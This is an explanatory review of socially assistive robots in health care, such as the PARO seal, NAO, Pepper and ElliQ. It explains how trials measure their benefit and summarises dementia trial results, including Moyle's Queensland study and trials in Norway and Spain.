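# Socially assistive robots in health care: the evidence on benefits and risks for physical and mental wellbeing

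## What is a socially assistive robot, and how is its effect measured?

A socially assistive robot helps a person through social interaction, not physical force. It speaks, shows pictures, moves or reacts to touch, while the person does the task, such as lifting a weak arm, taking a tablet on time or talking to someone nearby. Care homes, hospitals and clinics use these robots, and some people keep one at home. Researchers have tested them mostly with older people who have dementia, with autistic children, with children in hospital and with adults recovering from a stroke.

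*Defining Socially Assistive Robotics*, a 2005 paper by the University of Southern California roboticists David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, defined the field as the overlap of assistive robotics and socially interactive robotics. Assistive robotics covers any robot that gives aid or support to a person, though until then the term had mostly meant robots that help disabled people through physical contact. Socially interactive robotics covers robots that interact with people for the sake of the interaction itself. A socially assistive robot interacts with people in order to help them, and under the paper's definition that help should bring "measurable progress" in convalescence, rehabilitation or learning.

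Their example was stroke. Engineers had built robot arms that take hold of a patient's limb and move it. But in constraint-induced therapy, one of the most effective treatments, a human therapist only reminds and coaches the patient to use the weak limb again and again. This requires no physical contact, so a robot could do some of the coaching. A robot that never pushes or pulls a patient is also safer, which makes it easier to test and put to use.

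Feil-Seifer and Matarić defined socially assistive robots as helping people "without physical contact", but one of the best-known is a seal made for stroking. Their examples included pet-like companions for older people, so the sensible reading is that a person may stroke, hug or carry the robot, but the robot does not physically move the person.

### What the term leaves out

*The Upcoming Role for Nursing and Assistive Robotics* (Christoforou, Avgousti and colleagues, 2020) divides assistive robots the same way, into socially and physically assistive ones. Physically assistive robots help someone stand, sit or walk, drive a wheelchair around obstacles, or handle a spoon for a person who cannot use their arms. Other machines help nurses lift and transfer patients. A carer can also wear an exoskeleton, a powered or sprung frame, to lift more with less strain on the back. Surgical robots belong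 to a separate branch of medical robotics.

Telepresence robots can be confused with socially assistive ones because they too may roll up to a bed and start talking. The voice, however, belongs to a doctor, nurse or relative somewhere else, who steers the robot and appears on its screen. Some robots do both jobs. "Alter-Ego", a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital, lets a doctor attend to patients from a distance, but it also fetches water for them and shows them the way to their treatment, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026), a review of 34 randomised trials, excluded telepresence robots under a clinician's control, along with surgical robots and exoskeletons that have no social function.

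Telepresence is also different from remote operation, which researchers often call "Wizard of Oz". In remote operation, a hidden person controls what the robot says or does, and the user may believe that the robot is acting by itself. A trial that uses this method tests the robot together with its hidden operator, which is different from the product a care home could buy.

Smart speakers and chatbots are not socially assistive robots because they lack a moving body. A smart speaker normally waits for a command, and a chatbot exists only as text or voice on another device. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work for a robot maker, uses the word "semi-embodied" for a tabletop robot that runs on a language model, an AI system trained on text that generates replies instead of following a fixed script. The robot converses much as a chatbot does,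 but it shares a room with the user, moves, and can detect that somebody is there.

A robot does not need to look like a person or an animal to be socially assistive. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory is piloting in the apartment of a couple, where the husband has dementia and a brain injury. Several times a day, the robot rolls into the living room, asks whether he wants to exercise, and prompts him to eat lunch or drink water. Older adults in the laboratory's focus groups said it looked like a coat hanger, and many would have preferred a pet.

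### What the user sees, hears and touches

Some socially assistive robots speak, in either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, and robotic pets purr, bark or meow. Feil-Seifer and Matarić reported from early work that stroke patients preferred the recorded human voice. Recordings only work when the designers know in advance everything the robot will have to say, so a robot that composes its replies with a language model needs synthetic speech. Microphones pick up what the user says. In 2005, recognising speech in a noisy room, such as a care-home lounge with the television on, was still an unsolved problem.

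The visual elements are a face, lights, a screen and one or more cameras. Some faces are solid, with eyes that blink, and others are drawn on a display. Stretch 4 shows googly eyes on its screen, then switches to an exercise video once the user agrees to a workout. A touchscreen also lets people choose from a schedule or a map, which is tedious to do by voice, and gives people who have lost their speech to illness another way to use the robot. Cameras let a robot detect when someone enters the room and, in some models, recognise a face.

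A socially assistive robot's movements can include gesturing, turning its head or body towards a person (which people tend to read as gaze), crossing a room, and reacting when someone strokes or lifts it. A robot can point at an object so that it and the person attend to the same thing, or demonstrate an arm exercise for a patient to copy. To correct the exercise, it must also sense the patient's posture.

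A robot's motors and body cost money. In 2005, Feil-Seifer and Matarić asked why anyone should use a robot that doesn't touch people, and whether a handheld computer would do instead. They did not know whether a body improves health outcomes, and this report returns to the question below when it discusses the choice of comparison group.

### Five robots that recur in the research

PARO is a robotic pet modelled on a baby harp seal. It is about the size of a human baby and weighs 2.5 kg, according to JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*. Under its antibacterial fur are sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and position. Its reactions include blinking and moving its head and limbs, according to Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal*. It recognises about 50 words and can learn a name, but it does not talk. Takanori Shibata began work on animal-shaped therapy robots at a Japanese national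 institute in 1993 and put PARO on sale in 2005. The United States has classed it as a Class II medical device, the middle of three risk classes, since 2009. People in more than 30 countries had used over 6,000 of them, according to *PARO Robots* (2019), a profile from Japan's space agency, JAXA. Trial participants are typically older people with dementia in care homes.

Joy for All pets, from the American company Ageless Innovation, are robotic cats, dogs and birds for much the same people. The company describes a cat with soft fur, sensors that respond to motion and touch, and a purr that the user can feel. It runs on four ordinary batteries. *Interactive Companion Pet*, a state directory entry from Minnesota Aging and Disability Resources, lists the pets for people with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, and says the bird can perch on a walking frame.

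NAO is a humanoid robot that stands 58 cm tall, weighs 5.6 kg and walks on two legs. Its joints can move in 25 independent ways, called degrees of freedom, so it can dance, wave or demonstrate an exercise. It has cameras, microphones and touch sensors, and can speak several languages. Maxtronics, which now makes NAO, says there are more than 20,000 in over 70 countries, many of them in schools and research laboratories. Health researchers mostly use NAO with children, including autistic children who practise social skills with it.

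Like NAO, Pepper was originally made by the French company Aldebaran. It is larger than NAO but shorter than an adult, and it moves on wheels. Its designers intended it to identify human faces and emotions, and it is used in reception halls, shops and museums, according to ActuIA's *Aldebaran seeking a buyer, forced to cut nearly half of its workforce*. Care homes and hospitals adopted it later, and there it speaks and gestures to groups or single patients. Production stopped in 2020 or 2021 after sales of about 17,000, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025). Many results from trials of Pepper therefore became available to buyers only after its maker had stopped building it.

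ElliQ is a companion robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It looks like a small table lamp beside a touchscreen and has no face. Its upper part lights up and swivels towards the user, and a camera and microphone allow it to start a conversation without waiting for a command. It can suggest a stretch, remind the user about medication or set up a video call. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), some of them from the company, found in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that the robot suits older adults who live alone and do not consider themselves socially active. The user needs to be able to speak, hear and touch a screen. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower who has had an ElliQ for about four years. He plays games on it and sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. The company sells ElliQ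 as a consumer product, not as a medical device.

### How researchers measure a benefit

Makers claim strong results for their robots. SAEM's *PARO Robot-AIST*, an exhibitor listing for a 2026 emergency-medicine meeting, calls the robot seal PARO a "proven clinical intervention". Testing such a claim requires comparing people who receive a robot with similar people who do not. Those who receive one may feel better after ten weeks because they have settled into the care home, because a new doctor changed their medication, or because they agreed to take part at their lowest point and would have improved anyway.

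A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the robot. The groups then start out alike on average, so a difference at the end that is larger than chance would produce suggests that the robot sessions had an effect. Chance can allocate each person individually or, in a cluster randomised trial, whole care homes or wards. Cluster trials suit a robot that sits in a shared lounge, where everyone will meet it. Of the 34 trials that Kim and Jeon gathered, 24 randomised individuals and 10 randomised clusters. Cluster trials need more people because residents of one home share staff, routines and food, and so resemble each other. With 20 residents per home and even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), a cluster trial needs about twice as many people to be as informative as a trial that randomises individuals.

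What the other group receives matters just as much. Under usual care, people get their normal care and no extra activity. A trial of this sort can show whether adding robot sessions is better than adding nothing, but it cannot separate the effect of the robot from the effect of everything that came with it. A session usually includes a facilitator, who is a staff member or researcher who introduces the robot and guides the activity. Twenty minutes with a friendly person may do some good without any robot.

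An attention control gives the comparison group equal time with a person, a plush toy, a tablet, a reading session, or the same robot switched off. Comparing a robotic seal with a plush one tests whether the electronics add any benefit, and comparing a robot with a tablet that runs the same exercise programme tests whether a physical body does, a question Feil-Seifer and Matarić left open. A robot that improves on usual care but does no better than a plush toy may still be worth having, although the toy is cheaper.

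Patients in a drug trial don't know whether they are taking the real pill, but everyone in a robot trial can see whether there is a robot in the room. Patients, relatives and nurses who fill in the questionnaires may report an improvement because they expect one. Researchers can reduce this problem by using raters who do not know which group a person belongs to, or sensors that record sleep or movement.

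### Reading the numbers

Trials use different questionnaires, so reviewers need a common unit to combine their results. The usual one here is Hedges g, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's score is from their group's average.

Suppose that nurses rate agitation on an invented scale from 0 (calm) to 10 (extremely agitated). After ten weeks the 20 people in the robot group average 5 points and the 20 in the comparison group average 6. The standard deviation is 2 points in both groups. The difference is 1 point, and 1 divided by 2 gives 0.5. Small trials slightly exaggerate this figure, so Hedges g includes a correction, in which N is the total number of people:

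g = (difference in averages ÷ standard deviation) × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

With N = 40, the correction is 0.98 and g is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the robot group would be calmer than the average person in the comparison group. If individual scores had varied more, with a standard deviation of 4, the same one-point difference would give a g of about 0.25.

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. Kim and Jeon apply these labels as strict bands, so the invented trial, at 0.49, would count as "small", while a result of 0.50 would count as "moderate". The labels are therefore only a rough guide. The value of g also does not show whether a one-point drop on the scale makes the resident's evening noticeably better. In the figures below, a positive g favours the robot, even when the aim is to lower a score.

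The invented trial had only forty people, and a different forty would have given a somewhat different result. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of average effects compatible with the data. Here it runs from about −0.14 to 1.12, which includes both a large benefit and no benefit. With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between 0.30 and 0.70. Researchers generally call a result statistically significant when the 95% interval excludes zero, so a non-significant result in a small trial does not establish that the robot is useless.

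A meta-analysis combines several trials into one weighted average, in which the more precise trials usually count for more. The confidence interval applies only to that average. For a care-home manager who wants to know what to expect in a home that was not in any of the trials, the prediction interval is more useful, because it is the range in which the true effect in a new setting is expected to fall. Suppose eight trials give an average g of 0.4, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.7 and a prediction interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The robots helped on average across the places studied, but in a new home they might help a lot, have no effect or do slight harm.

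I² estimates the percentage of the variation among trial results that comes from real differences between the trials rather than chance. Near 0%, chance alone could explain why the results differ. A high figure suggests that the trials measured different things. I² reached 90% in Kim and Jeon's pooled analysis of stress and pain, which combined children having needles with older adults with long-term distress. Because I² is a proportion, it does not give the size of the differences in points or in g, so the prediction interval is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a robot.

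GRADE, finally, is a rating that reviewers give to a whole body of evidence on one outcome. It has four steps: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers take off a step, or two for a very serious problem, for each of these faults:

- risk of bias, such as raters who know who had the robot
- inconsistency, when trials disagree without a good explanation
- indirectness, when the people or robots studied differ from those in question
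- imprecision, when the interval is too wide to settle the matter
- reporting bias, when unfavourable results have probably stayed unpublished

The certainty rating for robot trials almost always drops one step for bias, because of the blinding problem, and it falls to low if their results are also inconsistent. A rating of "very low" means that the true effect could be very different from the estimate, in either direction. A review can correctly report both a moderate average benefit and very low certainty for the same outcome.

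## How is a robot supposed to improve someone's health?

A socially assistive robot runs a loop that engineers call sense, decide and act. Its sensors detect something the person does, its program selects a response, and its motors, speaker or lights carry out that response. The person reacts, and the loop starts again. The robot doesn't give drugs or move the person's limbs, so any effect on health has to come from what the person feels or does during this exchange, or from what other people do because of it.

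### A session with PARO

In a Japanese care facility, the same staff member carried PARO, a robotic seal, to each resident's private room and stayed for 15 minutes. Takayanagi, Kirita and Shibata (2014) describe these sessions in *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia*, and report that usually one in ten people or more refuse at this point. Therapists interviewed for *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility* went back to residents who had been wary of the seal, and some of those residents then stroked it.

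Suppose a resident with dementia strokes the back of PARO, a robotic seal. PARO has twelve touch sensors under its fur, touch-sensitive whiskers and three microphones (Geva, Uzefovsky and Levy-Tzedek, 2020, *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*). The sensors register her hand and the program selects a response. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, describes a basic model of emotions inside PARO, with states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness, so the response probably depends on more than the last touch. The seal then moves its tail, opens and closes its eyes, and squeals. It cannot crawl towards her or change its sounds, according to *Social robots in advanced dementia*.

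The resident may laugh, talk to the seal, or mention a dog she once had. The facilitator can then ask about the dog, and in a shared lounge a neighbour may join in. Some of the benefit of a PARO session could come from this conversation between people, with the robot mainly giving them something to talk about.

### A session with ElliQ

ElliQ, a lamp-like companion robot, starts sessions itself. When it senses someone nearby, its program chooses what to suggest. According to Broadbent and colleagues, it bases the choice on the person's past behaviour and preferences, the sentiment in what they say, and what is going on in their day. The robot might ask how the person slept, talk about the answer and offer a breathing exercise. It logs the exchange and uses the log to help choose later suggestions. Some users were surprised or annoyed to be prompted several times a day.

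After at least 30 days, ElliQ asks a short set of questions about loneliness, health, cognition, mood and quality of life. This is convenient, but people may give kinder answers when the robot they are rating asks the questions.

Patients can also choose to share a weekly summary of the log with their doctor. The developers designed it with a family practice to flag what needs attention, because family doctors had no time for detailed daily reports on dozens of patients. The summary can improve health only if a doctor reads it, sees something that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and acts on it.

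### Seven routes to a benefit

Each session combines several possible causes of improvement. The table lists each cause, what must be true for it to work, and the comparison that would isolate it.

| Route | What must be true | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and comfort | Stroking something soft calms the person or eases pain, and the person wants to touch it | Stroking the robot against having it nearby, then the robot against a plush toy |
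| Company | The person experiences the robot as company, and still does once the novelty effect has faded | Months with the robot against months with a device that offers the same music, games and news without a character |
| Starting contact between people | People talk to each other more because the robot is there | The same group and facilitator with another shared object, counting only talk between people |
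| Reminders and routine | The person forgets the task, rather than refusing it, and acts on the prompt | The same reminders from a phone or alarm, counting doses taken |
| Coaching | The exercise itself works, and the robot gets people to do more of it or do it better | The same programme on a tablet or a printed sheet, counting repetitions |
| Distraction | Pain or fear is short-lived and eases when attention moves elsewhere | The robot against a cartoon during the same procedure |
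| Predictable practice of a skill | A partner that behaves the same way each time makes practice easier, and the skill carries over to people | Equal practice time with a therapist, then a test with an unfamiliar person and no robot |

Comparing a robot with usual care cannot show which of these routes produced a benefit. Comparing it with a plush toy, or preferably with the same robot switched off, keeps the fur, the face and the facilitator, so any advantage of the working robot should come from its movement, sound and response. The largest PARO trial, which the section on dementia covers, included a comparison of this kind. Separating the effect of movement from that of response would require another group, with a robot that moves at random whatever the person does.

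Comparing a robot with a tablet can test whether the robot's physical body makes a difference, provided that both deliver the same words, voice and exercises, but this match is hard to arrange.

Takayanagi and colleagues compared PARO, a robotic seal, with a stuffed lion. They filmed 30 residents, 19 with mild or moderate dementia and 11 with severe dementia, once with each, and two raters coded six minutes of each video. Both groups talked more to PARO and showed more positive expressions with it, which suggests that movement and response hold people's interest. But when residents with milder dementia had the lion, they talked more to the staff member, who also started more conversations. PARO seems to have replaced some human conversation in these one-to-one sessions, which counts against the idea that it starts contact between people. Takayanagi and colleagues concluded that PARO might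 make staff more willing to engage with residents, although they did not measure this. They also did not vary the order in which residents met the robot and the toy, and they left three to six months between the sessions, long enough for dementia to progress. One of the three researchers, Takanori Shibata, invented PARO and supplied the robots free.

Geva and colleagues separated the effect of touching PARO from that of having it nearby. They applied heat to the forearms of 83 healthy young adults, at temperatures each person had earlier rated mildly or strongly painful. Sixty-three took the test before PARO entered the room, while it sat active nearby, and while stroking it. Their average rating of the stronger heat fell from 5.1 out of 10 to 4.1 with PARO nearby and 3.1 while stroking it. The other 20 never saw the robot, and their ratings also fell, from 5.7 to 4.3 and then 4.8. Having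 PARO in the room therefore did no better than repeating the test, while stroking it lowered ratings by about one more point. The experiment did not include a plush toy, so stroking any soft object might have done the same, and stroking may also distract people more than looking does.

The biology of the comfort route is also unsettled. Geva and colleagues measured oxytocin, a hormone linked to affectionate touch, in saliva. They had reason to expect a rise, but oxytocin fell by about a fifth in the PARO group and stayed level in the other group. After seeing this result, they suggested that the participants had become less stressed, since stress also raises oxytocin.

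### Does the robot need a body?

Early research favoured physical robots. *The Effects of Physically Embodied Multiple Conversation Robots on the Elderly* cites Kidd and Breazeal, who found that people thought a physical robot more credible and informative than a virtual one, and Li, who concluded that robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on a screen. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites more recent experiments that found no significant difference in how people perceived or behaved towards a robot in person and through a screen.

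In experiments with language models, voice-only assistants have sometimes done better than robots. *Botson* (2026) compared a low-cost robot with a voice-only assistant, both running on GPT-4o. Users gave the voice-only assistant an average score of 4.33 for helpfulness and the robot 2.83, but trusted their answers equally. They commented that the voice-only assistant sounded more natural and that conversation with it flowed better, so the robot may have scored lower because of its speech rather than its body.

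*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared voice alone with a virtual human, whose body is only an image. Voice alone scored higher out of 10 for both trust (7.5 against 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). The standard deviations were around 1.4 to 1.8, so the gap in trust is small and the gap in effectiveness is moderate. These scores are opinions about a conversation and don't measure health outcomes.

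The most closely matched comparison of a robot and a voice-only device for older people is *Voice Over Body?* (Seaborn, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put the same AI and synthetic voice into a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker, and had each one lead group conversations. The agent encouraged quiet people and cut short those who talked too long. The researchers had expected the robot to get higher usability ratings. They concluded that very talkative people may be better suited to the speaker, so the value of a body may depend on the user.

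A study of university students was more favourable to having a physical robot. The students did daily exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy at home, and a robot running on a language model reduced distress and short-term anxiety more than a chatbot or a worksheet did, according to Fu, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Personalized Socially Assistive Robots With End-to-End Speech-Language Models*. The team overlaps with that of the earlier study, and results from students may not apply to care-home residents. The comparison is still useful here because it measured symptoms. A hospital trial of the robot bear Huggable, covered in the section on children, made a similar comparison.

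Pooled figures are only weak evidence that robots reduce loneliness more than other conversational devices do. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports the average fall in loneliness among older people, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It was 0.479 in four robot studies and 0.274 in six studies of chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters. The confidence interval for robots, 0.023 to 0.935, contains the whole interval for the other devices, 0.174 to 0.374. Both figures compare the same people before and after, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The studies also recruited different people, which may explain some of the difference.

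### Script, hidden operator or language model

A scripted robot follows rules that its designers wrote in advance. The simplest scripts say the same thing whatever the user does, but more often the user's answer determines which prepared step comes next. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, González, Geiskkovitch and Young (2023) programmed a NAO, a small humanoid robot, to ask one of 19 questions, such as "What has been on your mind lately?", and then two follow-ups from a list of 25. Apart from recognising "yes" and "no", the robot measured only the volume of sound, to judge when the person had finished speaking. It spent 48 hours in the home of each of 14 older adults. All of them held conversations with it and none reported confusion or errors, although their opinion of social robots generally fell over the two days. A script makes a robot predictable and lets its designers control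 every sentence, but it limits the depth of the conversation.

Autism researchers long usually used remote operation, in which a hidden person supplies the robot's hearing, judgement or timing. Of the 32 studies in *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism*, 19 used a remotely operated robot, 10 used an autonomous one and 3 used a mixture. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a review of robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, found that every intervention it covered used remote operation.

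Maure and Bruno (2025) found a different balance in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of 70 studies published between 2019 and mid-2023. The robot was fully autonomous in 69% of the studies, partly autonomous in 17%, and entirely controlled by a person in 14%. But the review's search required the words "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", which favours autonomous robots, so the figures do not show that remote operation is disappearing.

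A trial of a remotely operated robot partly tests its operator. In *Smiles as a Signal of Prosocial Behaviors Toward the Robot*, children with autism met a NAO that walked and fell over so that they could help it up. An operator in another room moved the robot, following a therapist's cues in real time. If a child improves this way, the improvement comes from the robot and two attentive adults together. An autonomous NAO would have to detect the child's hesitation itself, and might miss it. A clinic that wanted the same result would also have to pay for the operator.

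Remote operation is still useful early on, because there is little point in automating a robot that does not help even when a skilled person operates it. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, a review of randomised trials, accepted remotely operated robots because it examined outcomes rather than autonomy. Maure and Bruno report the ethical objection that the method requires the operator to deceive the user.

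Language models let a robot hold an open-ended conversation without a hidden human operator. Maure and Bruno found no autonomous robot in their 70 studies that could do this, probably because the technology was too new. Kian, Ignatova and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)*. A student sits at a laptop beside Blossom, a tabletop robot that costs about $400. The laptop shows the exercise on a web page and collects the answer. GPT-4o writes a reply over the internet, and another online service turns the reply into speech. A small computer in the robot plays the speech and moves the body, then signals the web page to go on to the next step. The exercises follow a fixed order, so the model supplies the wording within a script.

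This kind of control creates a different problem for trials, because the replies vary from person to person and the software can change during or after the study. ElliQ's maker updates its software every three to four weeks, so a robot that did well in a trial may not behave the same way a year later. A language model can also produce unsafe replies, which the section on physical and psychological harm covers.

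### Where conversation breaks down

Speech recognition is weakest for some of the people these robots are meant to help. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, a speech-recognition model, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, averaged about 0.12 for people with normal cognition, 0.14 for those with mild cognitive impairment and 0.32 for those with dementia. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and quieter, rougher voices led to more errors.

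The gap may be wider in a living room, because people in this study read prepared sentences instead of speaking freely. But both versions of Whisper were small enough to run on a laptop, and the larger one narrowed the gap, so a bigger model running online would probably do better. Cohn and colleagues left two people with dementia out of the error analysis because they had trouble saying "Alexa", the word that wakes the device. A robot avoids that problem if it starts the conversation itself, as ElliQ does, or wakes at a touch, as González's NAO did.

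Talking robots can also be slow to reply, and a robot that stays silent too long seems inattentive. Many use one program to turn speech into text, another to write a reply, and a third to turn the reply into sound, and each step takes time. Fu and colleagues replaced these programs with a single model that takes in and produces speech directly, and 11 students rated its turn-taking 5.45 out of 7. However, the students held down a mouse button while they spoke and released it when they had finished, so the robot did not have to detect whose turn it was.

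Dementia makes it harder for a robot to take turns in conversation. *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025) explains that people with the condition may leave longer gaps before answering or start speaking over the other person. A robot that treats two seconds of silence as the end of a turn will interrupt someone who is searching for a word, but waiting longer slows every exchange. People also signal without sound. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) recorded seven cases in which a user showed that they wanted to interrupt, for example by opening their mouth, and the robot could not detect it.

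Language models repair some of this damage because they can often guess the meaning of a sentence with a wrong word in it, but they cannot recover words that the microphone never captured. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), based on a month in older people's homes, found that even an assistant running on a language model sometimes stopped listening too early or misheard. In *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze (2024) listed frequent interruptions, repetitive and superficial conversation, and confusion over outdated or incorrect information in their earlier tests, which used GPT-3.5. Later models are likely to repeat themselves less and get fewer facts wrong. Interruptions depend more on the microphone, the room and how the robot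 decides that someone has finished speaking, so a better language model will not remove them by itself.

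## Do robots help people with dementia?

Dementia damages memory and judgement, and often causes neuropsychiatric symptoms such as agitation, anxiety and apathy. These symptoms wear out staff, and the drugs doctors usually prescribe for them have uncertain benefits and known side effects. Researchers have therefore tried robots, mostly the robotic seal PARO and mostly in care homes.

### The largest trial

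Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, recruited 415 residents with dementia from 28 care homes in South-East Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned nine homes to receive the robotic seal PARO, ten to receive the same seal with its robotic features disabled, and nine to continue usual care. The residents averaged about 7 out of 30 on a cognition test, which is very low.

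For ten weeks, a research assistant brought each resident the seal three times a week in the afternoon, when agitation tends to peak. The assistant gave the same short introduction each time, let residents do what they liked with the seal, and took it back after 15 minutes. No facilitator was there to start a conversation, so the trial tested the seal with less human help than most care homes would give.

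To measure engagement, mood and agitation, the researchers filmed each resident for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it, and coders timed how long the resident showed each behaviour or emotion. In the usual-care homes, the researchers filmed any half hour of the afternoon. Care staff also filled in the short form of the Cohen-Mansfield Agitation Inventory, a 14-item questionnaire about how often the resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks.

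The table gives the main result for each comparison after ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the group named first, and an asterisk marks an interval that excludes zero. The first two rows have only one comparison, because residents under usual care had no seal to look at or talk to.

| Outcome | PARO against switched-off seal | PARO against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
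|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05)* | – | – |
| Talking while engaged with it | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40)* | – | – |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94)* | 0.32 (−0.45 to 1.10) |
| Less time with a neutral expression | −0.50 (−2.86 to 1.86) | 3.09 (0.45 to 5.72)* | 3.58 (1.26 to 5.91)* |
| Less agitation on video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79)* | 2.05 (−0.48 to 4.57) |
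| Less agitation reported by staff | 0.99 (−3.78 to 5.76) | 1.89 (−2.02 to 5.81) | 0.90 (−4.11 to 5.92) |

Moyle and colleagues found that people given a working PARO clearly paid it more attention than people given a switched-off one. The difference was 0.61 for looking and 0.29 for talking, measured as Cohen's d (Hedges g without the correction for small samples). The working seal was no better than the switched-off one for mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, it increased pleasure and reduced agitation seen on video, but the effects were small (0.20 and 0.12), and the staff questionnaires showed no difference between any of the groups.

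Without the switched-off seal as a comparison, those gains over usual care would have seemed to come from the seal's robotic features. The two seals may still differ in their effect on mood, because the confidence interval for the difference in pleasure only just includes zero. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be enough when money is short.

The residents' pleasure also faded. PARO gave more pleasure than usual care, but the gap shrank from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth, and had disappeared by week 15, five weeks after the last session. PARO gave more pleasure than the switched-off seal only in week 1. This looks like a novelty effect, although PARO still had some appeal after ten weeks.

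Anger rose slightly in the PARO group, and the difference from usual care was significant in weeks 1 and 5. In the videos, the anger came from a few residents who were cross at being interrupted, at other residents handling the seal, or at having it taken away, and none of them was angry with the seal itself.

Each coder in the trial worked on only one group. This kept them from knowing about the other groups, but a strict or lenient coder could have created an apparent difference between groups. Agreement between coders was very high, so this probably matters little. A bigger problem is that many staff left their questionnaires blank or half finished. The researchers filled the gaps with the resident's previous score, which tends to hide change.

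Moyle and colleagues thought more sessions might help. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* compared one session a week with three in six facilities for a month, with residents again using the seal by themselves. Among 85 people, the estimate for symptom severity favoured three sessions by 1.98 points, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 4.10, which includes no difference. The researchers call this a clinically significant trend and attribute the lack of a clear result to the size of the trial. They may be right, but every facility used PARO, so even a clear result would not have shown whether one session a week is better than none.

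### Norway and Spain

A Norwegian trial used PARO more as a care home would. Ten nursing-home units, with 60 residents in total, were randomly assigned to PARO groups or usual care. Trained local nurses led the groups for half an hour twice a week for 12 weeks. Changes in agitation and depression did not differ significantly between the PARO and usual-care residents at the end of that period. Three months later they did, by 5.5 points on an agitation scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 10.97) and 3.9 points on a depression scale (0.43 to 7.33). The PARO residents had improved, while those in usual care had got worse.

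It is hard to see why the robotic seal would help residents more three months after the sessions ended than on the last day. In the Australian trial, the effects disappeared once the sessions stopped. The Norwegian trial's confidence intervals also come close to zero, and with only ten units, one bad month on a ward could affect the result. The finding needs a second trial before anyone relies on it. The same Norwegian research programme also measured sleep with wrist sensors and found that residents in the PARO groups slept longer and woke less often than the comparison group.

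*Social robots in advanced dementia* tested whether adding a robot improves therapy that residents already get. Therapists at a Madrid nursing home ran their usual sessions of memory, language and movement exercises for 30 to 40 minutes, twice a week for three months. In some living units they added PARO, NAO (a small humanoid robot) or a trained dog that carried flash cards and other objects in a vest. The comparison group had the same therapists and the same kind of session without the extra tool, which made it closer to an attention control than to usual care.

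In the first year, with 101 residents, apathy fell in both robot groups. The average score on the centre's own apathy scale fell from 48.4 to 44.7 with PARO and from 45.1 to 41.5 with NAO, but rose from 43.2 to 44.4 in the comparison group. However, residents in the NAO group had more delusions afterwards and did worse on one of two cognitive tests, and irritability rose in the PARO group.

In the second year, with 110 residents, the effect on apathy did not appear again, and quality of life changed in favour of the group without a robot. On the QUALID scale, where higher scores mean worse quality of life, the comparison group improved from 27.7 to 24.7, while the PARO group worsened from 25.4 to 26.8. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.044).

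This does not establish that PARO makes life worse. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real effect. The comparison group also started with the worse score, so it had more room to improve. The researchers randomised whole living units, but their statistical tests treated each resident as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The same problems apply equally to the fall in apathy, where the p value for PARO was 0.049. The researchers describe the changes in neuropsychiatric symptoms as "a random assortment of changes that were minimal at best".

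### Change within a group and difference between groups

At the day care centre attached to the same nursing home, 20 people had sessions with NAO over three months, and their total score for neuropsychiatric symptoms fell from 33.7 to 22.5. This is the largest improvement in the Spanish paper but the least trustworthy, because every patient there had NAO, so there is no way to tell how their scores would have changed without it. When 17 people at the centre had sessions with PARO the following year, nothing changed significantly.

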